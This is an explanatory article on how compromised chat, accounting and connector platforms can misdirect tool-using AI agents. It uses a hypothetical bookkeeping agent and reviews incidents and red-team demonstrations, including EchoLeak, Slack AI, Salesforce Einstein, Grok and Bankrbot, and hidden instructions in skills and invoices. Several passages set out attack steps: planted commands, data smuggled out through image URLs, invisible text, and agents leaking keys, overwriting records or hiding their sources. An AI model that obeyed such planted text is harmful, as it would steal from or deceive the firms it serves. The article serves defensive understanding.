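# How compromised outside platforms can misdirect AI agents that have access to tools

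## What does an agent trust when it reads from chat and accounting platforms?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. It reads data and takes actions by calling functions known as tools, which might read a ledger, send a message or schedule a payment. Companies connect agents to services that other firms operate, such as chat workspaces, email and accounting software. An upstream platform is an outside service whose content the agent reads before it acts. If an attacker takes over the platform, an account on it, or the link between it and the agent, the agent can receive false instructions or false records from a source that its owners set it up to rely on.

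In a hypothetical firm of 40 people, a bookkeeping agent can schedule payments and send messages. It reads the firm's chat workspace and accounting ledger, both hosted by outside companies. An invoice for $48,200 from a regular supplier falls due this week, and the finance manager asks the agent to pay whatever is due. Much as a human bookkeeper would, the agent opens the ledger, looks for an approval in the chat and makes the transfer.

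### The agent loop

The language model inside the agent can't open a ledger or move money. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, the model only emits a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Other software carries out the request and puts the result back into the conversation. For the supplier's invoice, the loop might run like this:

1. The software sends the model a system prompt, meaning standing instructions from whoever built or configured the agent, and a list of available tools. Here the system prompt tells the agent to pay any invoice that appears in the ledger and has an approval in the finance channel.
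2. The finance manager's request follows.
3. The model emits a tool call for unpaid invoices. The software queries the accounting platform and returns a record with the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and a bank account number.
4. The software sends the model everything so far plus that record. The model emits a second tool call, a search of the chat workspace for the supplier's name. The result includes a message, under the name of the head of purchasing, confirming that the goods arrived and approving the invoice.
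5. The model calls the payment tool with the amount and account number from the ledger record.
6. The model writes a short reply to the finance manager, and the loop ends.

Real agents repeat this cycle many more times. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, where one user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. After each call, the software appends the result to the prompt (the text it gives the model) and queries the model again with the longer prompt. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and the history carries over when the user sends another message. A forged chat message in step 4 would therefore remain part of the model's input for the rest of the conversation, or at least until the software condenses a long history.

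Before the model processes the prompt, software converts all of it into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model receives the system prompt, the manager's request, the bank details and the purchasing message as one sequence of tokens.

The software does label the different parts of a model's input. Bolin lists the roles that OpenAI's interface attaches to items in the initial prompt, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Anthropic's interface puts a tool result in a message with the user role, inside a block that identifies it as a tool result. But these labels only help if the model gives them the right weight. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers, that ordinary programs have separate, isolated channels for different kinds of input, while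 an agent keeps everything in one shared context, where untrusted text can imitate trusted text. The software developer Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens" and that models can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Training can make a model more likely to respect the labels, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will.

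### Connectors and access tokens

A connector is the software and stored credentials that link the agent to a platform. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools. The credential is usually an access token, a stored string that lets a program act on a platform without a password. The bookkeeping agent needs one token for the chat workspace and another for the ledger. Anyone who copies a token can generally do whatever the firm allowed the connector to do. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from an organisation that publishes software security guidance, warns that such machine accounts and keys may lack the session-based oversight of a human login, which raises the risk of token abuse.

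Connectors are also easy to overlook when people consider what contains an agent. Bolin notes that the sandbox in OpenAI's coding agent, which restricts file and network access, covers only the agent's own command-line tool. Tools connected through MCP have to enforce their own guardrails. Anthropic explains that the model receives a tool's description and the result it returns, but not the code that produces the result. If that code swapped two digits of an account number, the model would receive a well-formed record with the wrong number.

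### Whose instructions count

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent is meant to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the term similarly, for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes them from third parties, whose interests the model should only take into account. For the bookkeeping agent, the principals are the firm and the employees it has put in charge of payments. The supplier isn't a principal, although its invoice reaches the agent, and neither is the company that hosts the chat.

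Developers have tried to write this distinction into the rules for their models. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of intended model behaviour, ranks sources of instructions from OpenAI's own fixed rules down through developers and users. At the bottom, with no authority at all, it puts tool outputs and quoted text. A model should ignore instructions found there unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to them. (OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the document around five values in October 2026.)

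A useful office agent depends on the exception for delegation. The firm's system prompt tells the agent to treat an approval in the finance channel as permission to pay. This is a sensible instruction, but it gives certain chat messages some of the firm's authority even though they arrive as tool output. Someone who can forge such a message can use that authority. This is trust abuse, which means using the trust an agent gives a source to obtain actions that the source has no authority to order. The chat company has no right to order payments from the firm's account, but a message on its platform can release one.

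A rule telling an agent to ignore instructions in the data it reads also doesn't cover facts. A bank account number, for example, contains no command to ignore, and the agent has to use it to do its job.

### The confused deputy

The underlying security problem is older than language models. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff gave a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) permission to write files in the system directory where it was stored, so that it could collect usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write there,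 and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, but it had no way to state which authority it was using for a given write. Hardy observes that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when the staff granted the extra permission. Checking for the billing file by name would have helped little, since the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. His preferred remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, the compiler would hold its own for the statistics file, and neither could be used in place of the other.

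When the bookkeeping agent can only summarise chat messages, a malicious message can spoil a summary. Once the firm adds a payment tool, the same message might cause the agent to move money, even though the part of the agent that reads chat hasn't changed.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the modern version of the attack "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. An attacker who never talks to the model plants text in content that the agent will read, so that the agent acts against its principal's wishes. They demonstrated this against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems, and described delivery through web pages that a search would turn up and emails that an assistant would process. Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, directly compare the agent to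 Hardy's deputy, in that the attacker lacks access to the victim's files and credentials and gets the agent to use its own access.

The comparison fits best when the attacker plants a command, and less well when the attacker changes a fact. If the ledger holds the wrong account number for a supplier, the agent pays the invoice because the finance manager asked it to, using the authority the firm gave it for that purpose. It hasn't confused one source of authority with another, so separating the two, as Hardy proposed, would not by itself reveal that the number is wrong.

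### What the bookkeeping agent takes on trust

To say that an agent trusts something is only to say that it acts on it without checking it elsewhere. On the way to paying $48,200, the bookkeeping agent relies in this sense on at least these points:

- **The named sender wrote the message.** What reaches the model is a text field that holds the name of the head of purchasing. The chat platform filled in that field.
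- **The ledger's bank details are right.** An account number that someone changed last night looks just like one that has been there for six years. A tool might also return the record's edit history, but the history comes from the same platform.
- **The connector passed both on unaltered.** The model sees only the output.

A human bookkeeper usually relies on all of this too, but may also remember the old account number or hear in person from the head of purchasing that the goods never came. The agent has no comparable way to check the information unless someone builds one in.

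### Three attackers

How much of this an attacker can falsify depends on what they control.

An outsider can only submit content, either by emailing an invoice to the firm or by posting a message wherever the firm lets strangers post. They may claim that the finance manager has approved a new bank account, or they may address a command to the agent. But the platform will still record that the content came from outside, and the ledger will still hold the old account number. To steal the $48,200, the outsider has to get the agent to trust their words over the firm's records.

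An attacker who holds a real account or access token is in a much better position. With the head of purchasing's login, they can post an approval under that name, and with a ledger account that has editing rights, they can replace the supplier's bank details. The platform is still working as designed, and the name and timestamp it records are accurate, so the agent follows its instructions and pays the attacker. However, the attacker can do only what that account's permissions allow, and an uncompromised platform may keep a log of the edit that they can't erase.

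Someone who controls the platform or the connector can also falsify the log. They can put any name on a message, backdate it, or alter a record along with its history. They might show the agent one account number while the finance manager sees another. A hijacked connector is enough to do this, even if the platform itself hasn't been compromised. Asking the same platform again doesn't help, because the attacker can falsify the second answer too.

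Platform compromise means that an attacker controls a platform, an account on it or its connector, rather than only being able to post content as an outsider. The term covers two attackers, the account holder and the platform controller. They are the subject here because they defeat the most natural precaution, suspicion of strangers. A firm loses very little by telling its bookkeeping agent to disregard instructions in incoming invoices, but the agent can't do its job if it disregards the ledger and the finance channel.

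Much of the research starts with an outside attacker. Greshake and colleagues had attackers place text where an application was likely to retrieve it, and Willison's example is an email that asks the assistant to forward password resets. This is a sensible starting point because the attack needs no break-in and little technical skill, and as Kashyap and colleagues point out, control of a single web page or document may be enough. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 20 concern indirect injection. They treat system and user prompts as generally trusted and tool results as untrusted. That is a fair summary of the field's habits, but it puts a stranger's email and the firm's own ledger in the same category.

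Kashyap and colleagues use a broader threat model, in which the attacker can control tool responses and metadata. This covers much of what someone controlling a platform could do. But they assume the attacker wants the agent to do something outside the user's task, such as sending credentials to a stranger or running a program nobody asked for, and their defence looks for behaviour that departs from the task. When the task is to pay a supplier's invoice, such a defence would have very little to detect in a payment of the right amount, on the right day, to an account number supplied by a compromised ledger.

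## How do attackers gain control of a platform that agents rely on?

An attacker can post in the firm's finance channel or edit its ledger by using the same methods that intruders already use against office software: copying an access token, taking over an employee's account, breaching the vendor or tampering with the connector. These methods require no knowledge of language models, and one often leads to another. Six incidents from 2025 and 2026 cover all of these routes. In each, the attacker may only have taken data and credentials, or may also have fed instructions or false records to an agent.

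### Stolen access tokens

When the firm connects the bookkeeping agent to its ledger, an administrator approves a list of permissions and the accounting platform issues an access token to the connector. Many platforms use the OAuth standard for this. Any second login step happens only during the approval, so it doesn't stop someone who later uses a copied token. Many connectors also hold a refresh token, which they use to get new access tokens as old ones expire. A thief who also copies the refresh token may keep access for months.

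The stolen token's permissions determine what the thief can do. With a read-only chat token, the thief could see who approves invoices and how those people usually word an approval. That would help with a later forgery, but it wouldn't change anything the agent reads. But the bookkeeping agent also sends messages, so its token has to allow posting, which the thief could use to forge an approval. The forgery might fail if the agent's software checks the sender, because messages a program posts this way often carry the connector's name instead of an employee's. The ledger token is more dangerous. If the firm lets the agent edit supplier records, a thief with that token can replace the supplier's account number without using the chat.

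Attackers who compromise one platform can reach many of its customers, as the theft from Salesloft in August 2025 showed. Salesloft owns Drift, a chat agent that talks to visitors on company websites and passes sales leads to Salesforce, a customer database. Salesloft's investigation found that attackers had access to its account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, between March and June 2025. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that let Drift into its customers' systems. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers used those tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export records from customers' Salesforce databases. It estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

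The attackers searched the exported records for more credentials, including passwords and cloud access keys, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own access tokens in the data taken from it. The attackers also deleted the query jobs they had run, but Google noted that the logs survived. This is consistent with the limits of a stolen token, which lets its holder delete jobs within the account but not change the platform's own log.

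The attackers used tokens from Drift, an AI product, to access Salesforce directly, so they didn't need to deceive Drift's model. Salesloft and Google said the attackers copied data, but neither described altered records or instructions to an agent.

A similar theft followed in November 2025 through Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage their customer relationships. Salesforce noticed unusual activity from Gainsight's connected applications and revoked all of their tokens. Google's researchers counted more than 200 Salesforce databases that the attackers might have reached. As in the Drift theft, the known harm was exposure of customer data. Gainsight had itself been a victim of that theft, and the hackers told reporters that secrets from it had let them in. If so, the Drift theft also gave them a way into companies that may never have used Drift.

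### Hijacked employee accounts

An attacker with an employee's login has that person's permissions and can give approvals under that person's name instead of the connector's. The attacker can also read private conversations that the connector can't access. An administrator's account is worse because it may let the attacker approve their own connector, which could keep working after the administrator changes their password.

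Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, lost control of an employee's account in this way in 2026. Vercel says an attacker compromised Context.ai, a smaller company whose AI tool the employee used, and used that access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, which covers email and documents. From there the attacker entered some of Vercel's internal systems and read environment variables that Vercel hadn't marked as sensitive. Environment variables are settings that software reads when it starts, and they often contain passwords and keys.

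One employee's choice of an AI tool exposed credentials at Vercel, a company that other firms rely on to run their software. The attacker got in through the access that the employee had given the tool. Vercel's account describes stolen access and credentials but doesn't describe anyone feeding the tool false information.

### Breaches of the vendor

What an attacker can do after breaching the accounting company depends on which of its systems they reach. An intruder in a customer support system may only be able to look up records, while one who can write to the main database can change bank details for this firm and every other customer. In the Drift and Gainsight cases, the attackers went from the vendor to its customers' data on another platform, where they could do only what the tokens allowed.

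A flaw in a vendor's product can also expose one customer's data. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, reported that its own AI agents, acting as the attackers, had entered Anthropic's business systems this way. The agents got in through third-party software in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The systems they entered were for sales, human resources and IT, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

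Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian news report that relays the Washington Post, gives the most detailed list of what the researchers reached, including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that they had reached a limited set of internal information, but said that users' conversations with Claude, its source code and its model weights were not affected. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had blocked the access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the same flaws.

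According to Crónica Viva, Anthropic also thinks Cathedral exaggerated what its findings meant for national security. Even if it did, the researchers still got in through software made by other companies.

Crónica Viva lists only information that the intruders could read. That information would help someone planning trust abuse, who could learn from old chat messages how a company gives approvals and whose word it accepts. But an attacker would also need permission to post or edit before they could put anything false in front of an agent, and the reported findings don't include a case of that. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to corporate systems is already an enormous problem for everyone.

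### Connectors that change after an update

Connectors are software packages, and many setups download the newest version automatically, so a firm that inspected a connector before installing it may later run different code. Whoever publishes the package, or takes over the publisher's account, can change what the connector does at firms that approved an earlier version. They don't have to steal a token, because the firm has already given the connector one.

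In September 2025 the security company Koi found malicious code in postmark-mcp, a connector that let agents send email through the Postmark service. An independent developer had published the connector, and Postmark said it had no part in it. The connector worked as advertised for 15 versions, but the next, 1.0.16, added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. Depending on what a firm's agent sent, those copies could have included invoices or password resets.

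The agents that used postmark-mcp sent the emails their principals wanted, and had no way to notice the additional recipient because the connector added it after the model had written the message. Koi found that the connector was stealing emails, but a connector in that position could also have falsely reported that an email had been sent, or inserted a command into the text it returned to the agent.

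### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 attackers took cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Binance (2026) put the affected assets at about $6.34 billion, of which it and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November. It said it would cover the loss itself. The FBI blamed North Korea, which, as AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) notes, rejects the claim. (The headline is in Singapore dollars.)

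This is the incident that comes closest to an attack through an agent, because an AI tool helped the attackers on their way. What it did for them is much less clear than some headlines suggest, and it was only one step in a campaign of about five months:

- **June.** An engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets, whom the company calls Engineer A, searched online for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. But the attackers had learned what Engineer A did and who worked with him.
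- **September.** A fake recruiter contacted a second employee, Engineer B, through a real job-hunting site. After two interviews he downloaded an "assignment" onto his work computer. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, describes how the malware inside swapped part of a legitimate development tool for a malicious version and connected to the attackers' server.
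- **20 October.** Working from Engineer B's computer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to compromise the computers of Engineer A and a third employee, Engineer C. On Engineer A's they found a token that allowed them to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.
- **29 October.** The attackers logged on to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's credentials to deploy a container, and ran the script that began the theft.

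According to Binance, the AI tool helped the attackers move from one employee's computer to two others on 20 October. The company lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among their techniques. Muncaster, summarising Binance's report, writes that the attackers accessed the tool through Engineer B's computer to compromise the other two machines. AsiaOne similarly reports that they used the computer "plus an internal AI tool" to gain control of both. Binance doesn't say that the tool approved or sent any of the transfers.

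These descriptions don't establish whether anyone misdirected a model, and Binance's wording is consistent with three possibilities. If the tool was an agent that could run commands on engineers' machines, the attackers could have typed requests into it under Engineer B's login, and it would have carried them out as if they came from a principal. Or the tool's server may have stored credentials for other machines, and the attackers could have copied them and used them without going through the model, as happened with Drift. They might also have planted something in the tool that reached the other engineers when they next used it.

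Binance's repairs don't show whether its AI tool had too much access, because the company rebuilt the tool and its access controls but also rebuilt or replaced the other systems along the attackers' path. Binance describes its findings as initial and is keeping some technical details confidential. Bulusu (2026) reports in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* that the company has hired three outside security firms to review its procedures, so more may come out.

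The tool was also Binance's own, not a service from another company. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, stressed this in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He thought the attackers' use of the victim's AI was new, while the poisoned download, the fake recruiter and the stolen credentials were all familiar. "None of it required a model," he said of those other steps. He called it the first large incident in which the public record even raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Segal was not part of the investigation, but Binance's timeline supports his view that the other steps were ordinary.

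The final step was an older kind of trust abuse that, as far as Binance has described, involved no AI model. The attackers reached an internal service that signs wallet transactions and used it to start transfers outside the normal withdrawal process. Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that a private key (the secret that authorises transfers from a wallet) had leaked. The attackers did not need the keys once they could get the signing service to use them, much as someone who can forge an approval in the finance channel does not need the bookkeeping agent's payment credentials.

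Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five of Binance's internet-connected wallets sent 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP to the attackers, and 18,270 bitcoin followed. The attackers also had the signing service give their program partial control over one Ethereum wallet. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the program kept its control because the grant was recorded on Ethereum itself. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, and Binance cleared the grant 14 minutes later. A smaller firm could run into the same problem, because revoking a stolen ledger token would stop further edits but wouldn't restore the supplier's old account number or cancel a payment the agent had already scheduled.

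### How many agents did the attackers misdirect?

None of these six incidents includes a documented case of an attacker feeding instructions or false records to an agent. In five of them, the known harm was the theft or exposure of data and credentials. It is unclear whether the Binance incident is an exception, because typing commands into the AI tool under Engineer B's login would count as feeding instructions to an agent, but copying credentials from it would not.

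That zero covers only these six well-known breaches. Researchers have demonstrated that planted instructions can work, and a real case could easily go unnoticed. A bulk export tends to leave a burst of unusual queries, and stolen credentials may turn up in use elsewhere. But a changed account number leaves one edit by an authorised user, followed by a payment that the agent was supposed to make. Even a firm that discovers the loss might mistake it for ordinary invoice fraud, unless it has kept a record of what the agent read.

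A simpler explanation for the lack of cases is also that these attackers had little need of an agent. An attacker can export customer records with a stolen token, or order transfers directly after reaching the signing service. Misdirecting an agent becomes worthwhile when the agent has access that the attacker needs but lacks. For example, a thief with the head of purchasing's chat login can't move money from the firm's account, but the bookkeeping agent that reads the chat can move it.

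## How do instructions planted in a platform become actions by the agent?

Suppose the thief who has the head of purchasing's chat login posts one message in the finance channel. In it, the thief names the supplier, claims it has changed banks, and tells the agent to pay the $48,200 invoice to a new account today. If the agent pays, this is instruction injection, the form of indirect prompt injection in which an agent obeys planted text as a command.

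### From a chat message to a payment

Nothing happens until the agent reads the message, which it does in the ordinary course of its work:

1. **The thief posts the message.** The chat platform checks the login, which is valid, and records the head of purchasing as the sender.
2. **The agent retrieves it.** The finance manager asks for the payment as usual, and the agent's search of the chat for the supplier's name returns the thief's message.
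3. **The software adds the message to the model's input.** That input now contains two account numbers, an old one from the ledger and a new one from the chat.
4. **The model produces the next tool call.** It might pay the old account, or ask the finance manager which number is right. But the system prompt makes approvals in this channel a reason to pay, and the message comes from someone who often gives them. If the model treats it as an instruction, it emits a payment call with the new number.
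5. **The payment tool runs.** The software confirms that the agent may schedule payments and that the request is complete. The bank receives a valid request from the firm.
6. **The agent reports back.** It tells the finance manager that it has paid the supplier's invoice, which is what the manager wanted to hear.

Each access check passes correctly, because the head of purchasing is allowed to post in the channel, the connector is allowed to read it, and the agent is allowed to schedule payments. None of the checks examines why the agent chose this account number.

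The security company TrendAI got the same kind of sequence to work in a test described in *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*. A support agent read customers' tickets from a database and posted replies that the customers could see. The database also held login tokens, which the agent's account could read but the customers couldn't. TrendAI filed a ticket worded like an internal procedure. In two tool calls, the agent looked up the tokens and posted them as a reply to the ticket, where an attacker could have collected them.

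This test relied on a software flaw. The connector should only have allowed the agent to read the database, but a query written in a certain way could get around the restriction, and the ticket contained instructions to write one. The flaw had been public since August 2025. Hardly anyone would type such a query by accident, so TrendAI argues that the flaw was close to harmless until an agent could be manipulated into exploiting it. Docker, which distributed the connector, confirmed the finding in January 2026 and later removed the connector.

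A second test needed no flaw because the agent, whose only job was to set each ticket's priority, had permission to edit the database. A planted ticket led it to encrypt every customer's email address with the database's own encryption functions and then set the ticket's priority as usual. An investigator reading the logs would see that the agent's account had made every change. The researchers needed seven versions of the ticket to get one that worked reliably, and then repeated the attack with six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all of which are now more than a year old.

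The attacker TrendAI imagined was an outsider who had to disguise a strange request. The thief in the finance channel has an easier job, since a head of purchasing might well write about a supplier's bank details. Wording matters even less if the attacker can trigger a command that the agent already accepts. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how researchers at Manifold Security did this to Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click was real, so another browser extension could forge a click and make the assistant read the user's email. Because the tasks were Anthropic's own, there was no malicious text for a filter to find.

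### Chat and email assistants that leaked data

The first well-known demonstration on a workplace chat platform, in August 2024, involved Slack AI, which answers questions about the messages in a company's Slack workspace. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes an attacker who creates a public channel, stays its only member and posts an instruction there. Slack AI searches public channels whether or not the user has joined them. When another employee asked for a key they had saved in a private channel, Slack AI retrieved both the key and the attacker's instruction, and answered with a false error and a link for logging in again. The link contained the key, so clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker.

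The answer cited only the employee's private channel as its source, so the victim would have had trouble tracing the attack. Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, because letting any member of the workspace search public channels "is intended behavior". Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took this to mean that Slack didn't yet understand the problem. The search did work as designed, but the design let someone who could write in one channel get data out of another that they couldn't read. The attacker in the main demonstration also needed an account in the workspace, which a hijacked login would supply.

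EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked without the attacker having an account or the victim clicking anything. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Security attacked it with one email from outside the company. The email was long and repeated its instructions under headings about common office topics, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. It never mentioned AI, and its instructions read as though they were for the human recipient, which was enough to get them past Microsoft's filter.

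When an employee later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, Copilot picked out sensitive information from the other material it had retrieved and wrote it into the web address of an image. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image. The request, which contained the data, went through a Microsoft Teams service that the Copilot page was set to trust and then to the attacker's server. The attacker had also written in the email that its "recipient" should never refer to it, so Copilot did not list the email as a source.

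According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim contacted Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May. Microsoft said the flaw affected no customers. A case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls the attack the first known use of prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from a production AI system, though only the researchers are known to have taken data this way. The patch didn't end this line of attack on Copilot. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reports three newer zero-click methods, collectively called ReLeak.

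### Agents that changed records

The 2025 attack on Salesforce Einstein, an assistant inside Salesforce's customer database, is a closer match for the bookkeeping agent because that agent can edit and pay as well as read. Salesforce had designed Einstein to guard against planted instructions. When Einstein looked up records, the software displayed them to the user without having the model read them first. But Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* explains that the records stayed in the conversation, so the model read them when the user asked a follow-up question.

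Many companies let the public file support cases through a web form or by email. The researchers used this to plant instructions in the subject lines of four cases, because one subject line was too short to hold them all. An employee then asked Einstein for the open cases and asked what the first one was about. Einstein looked up the company's contacts and overwrote their email addresses. Einstein displays only the first three records, so the employee might never have seen the planted cases. The attack depended on the company having given Einstein a tool for updating contacts, which it doesn't have by default.

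In the version Zenity presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, the new addresses belonged to a domain the attacker controlled. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* adds that each one contained an encoded form of the original address. An attacker could therefore have received customers' mail and known whom it was for. Zenity Labs wrote that Salesforce gave no date for a fix and that the attack still worked. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*, however, quotes Salesforce as saying that it had fixed "the specific issue" on 11 July 2025 and that the issue was no longer exploitable. The same report describes a demonstration against Google's Gemini that closely resembles the example of the supplier's invoice. When a user asked for a certain customer's bank account,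 planted text led Gemini to give the attacker's account instead. Google said it had since deployed defences that fix this type of problem.

Finance products have had similar flaws. Ramp, a finance software company, offers an agent that edits spreadsheets without asking for approval. In PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, a user has a confidential financial model open and imports a set of industry statistics that contains an instruction in white text on a white background. When the user asks the agent to compare the model with the statistics, it inserts a formula that loads an image from the attacker's server, with the confidential figures in the web address. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026, and Ramp fixed it on 16 March.

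Anthropic's Claude for Excel had nearly the same weakness, even though it asked users to approve its edits. The approval prompt didn't show the formula, so users couldn't know what they were agreeing to. Anthropic added a red warning that displays the whole formula whenever the formula could contact an outside server.

### A theft through two agents

Researchers staged all of those attacks, but the strongest case from 2026 was a real theft. Text planted on the social network X led one AI system to pass a payment order to another. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at three billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB, worth between $150,000 and $200,000.

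Grok is a chatbot that replies to posts on X, and Bankrbot is a bot that makes cryptocurrency transactions. Grok was linked to a wallet that Bankrbot could use. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts that an attacker first sent this wallet a digital membership pass that raised Grok's permissions. The attacker then had Grok decode a message in Morse code. Grok publicly replied with the message in plain English, an order to transfer tokens, and tagged Bankrbot, which carried out the order.

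The wording of the attacker's post is uncertain, because the post had disappeared by the time CryptoSlate published *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, which relies on other people's descriptions of it. Most of the money came back, according to TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok*. But the transfer did happen, and the attacker didn't have to steal a login or a key to cause it.

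According to this description, Grok only translated a message, which is harmless in most settings. The translation became a payment order because Bankrbot acted on what Grok posted. This is trust abuse even though nobody had taken over Grok's account or X itself. The bookkeeping agent is vulnerable to the same abuse if it accepts an approval from another program in the finance channel, such as an assistant that summarises supplier emails.

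### Instructions from sources the user has accepted

Users usually find it harder to be suspicious of a platform than of a stranger's email. In December 2026, a platform turned out to be sending instructions to its customers' agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer in China was using an agent to query Alibaba Cloud through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries returned a long block of English text instead of an answer. The text instructed the agent to send back the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's instructions and list of tools.

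The developer suspected tampering, so he repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate, which was valid. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the text. It described the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop returning such material as prompts. There is no evidence that any agent complied, and the developer supplied nothing.

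As far as anyone knows, no attacker was involved. But the text came from the same place as the genuine answers, through the official tool and over a properly secured connection. An intruder who controlled the accounting platform could send the bookkeeping agent a command the same way. As The Hacker News points out, a valid certificate establishes where a response came from but doesn't make its instructions safe to follow.

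Users also accept instructions when they install a skill, a folder containing a text file that tells an agent how to do a certain kind of task, such as closing a company's books each month. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* (February 2026) describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger added a command to a copy of a skill about security practices from OpenAI's curated collection. He wrote the command in characters that some models can read but that don't appear on the screen, so a person reviewing the file would have seen only OpenAI's text. When Rehberger used the altered skill in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent ran his command, which fetched a script from his website and executed it.

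Rehberger had switched on automatic approval for such commands. A user who approved each one by hand could have noticed the command. When he tried again on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. He couldn't tell whether Anthropic had made this change on purpose. The company's chat website didn't have the same protection when he checked.

He altered only his own copy, and he found no hidden instructions when he scanned OpenAI's collection. But people do circulate malicious skills. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, from another security company, Snyk, reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on two public marketplaces, or about 2%.

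The rule that agents should ignore instructions in material they read is hard to apply to a skill, because a skill exists to instruct the agent. The user has already decided to trust the skill file, just as the firm has already decided that approvals in the finance channel count.

### How the harm spreads to other platforms

An agent with several connectors can read an instruction on one platform and carry it out on another that the attacker has no access to. Zenity's researchers planted text in a ticket in Jira, a service for tracking software projects. When the coding agent Cursor read the ticket, the attack could extract passwords and keys from the developer's computer, according to The Decoder. In another demonstration, the attacker shared a document with a ChatGPT user through Google Drive. When the user asked for a summary, ChatGPT searched the rest of the user's Drive for keys and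 sent them out. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI has patched this flaw. Zenity says the Cursor problem was one of several that vendors had declined to fix.

The damage can also spread within one platform. PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, from May 2026, found that text planted in a single sheet could expose workbooks across the user's account. The attack worked even when the user had required ChatGPT to get approval before editing.

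Criminals have begun to try something like this with invoices. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the company Sublime Security observed in October 2026. The attackers emailed financial controllers fake invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company. The visible part of each email was ordinary invoice fraud, with a fabricated reply chain and a discount about to expire. The emails also contained an invisible instruction for any AI agent that read the mailbox to forward the invoice, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts payable address. The forwarded copy would then come from a colleague's mailbox, which looks much more trustworthy than an unknown sender. Sublime's tests on several models had mixed results, and nobody has reported that the campaign succeeded.

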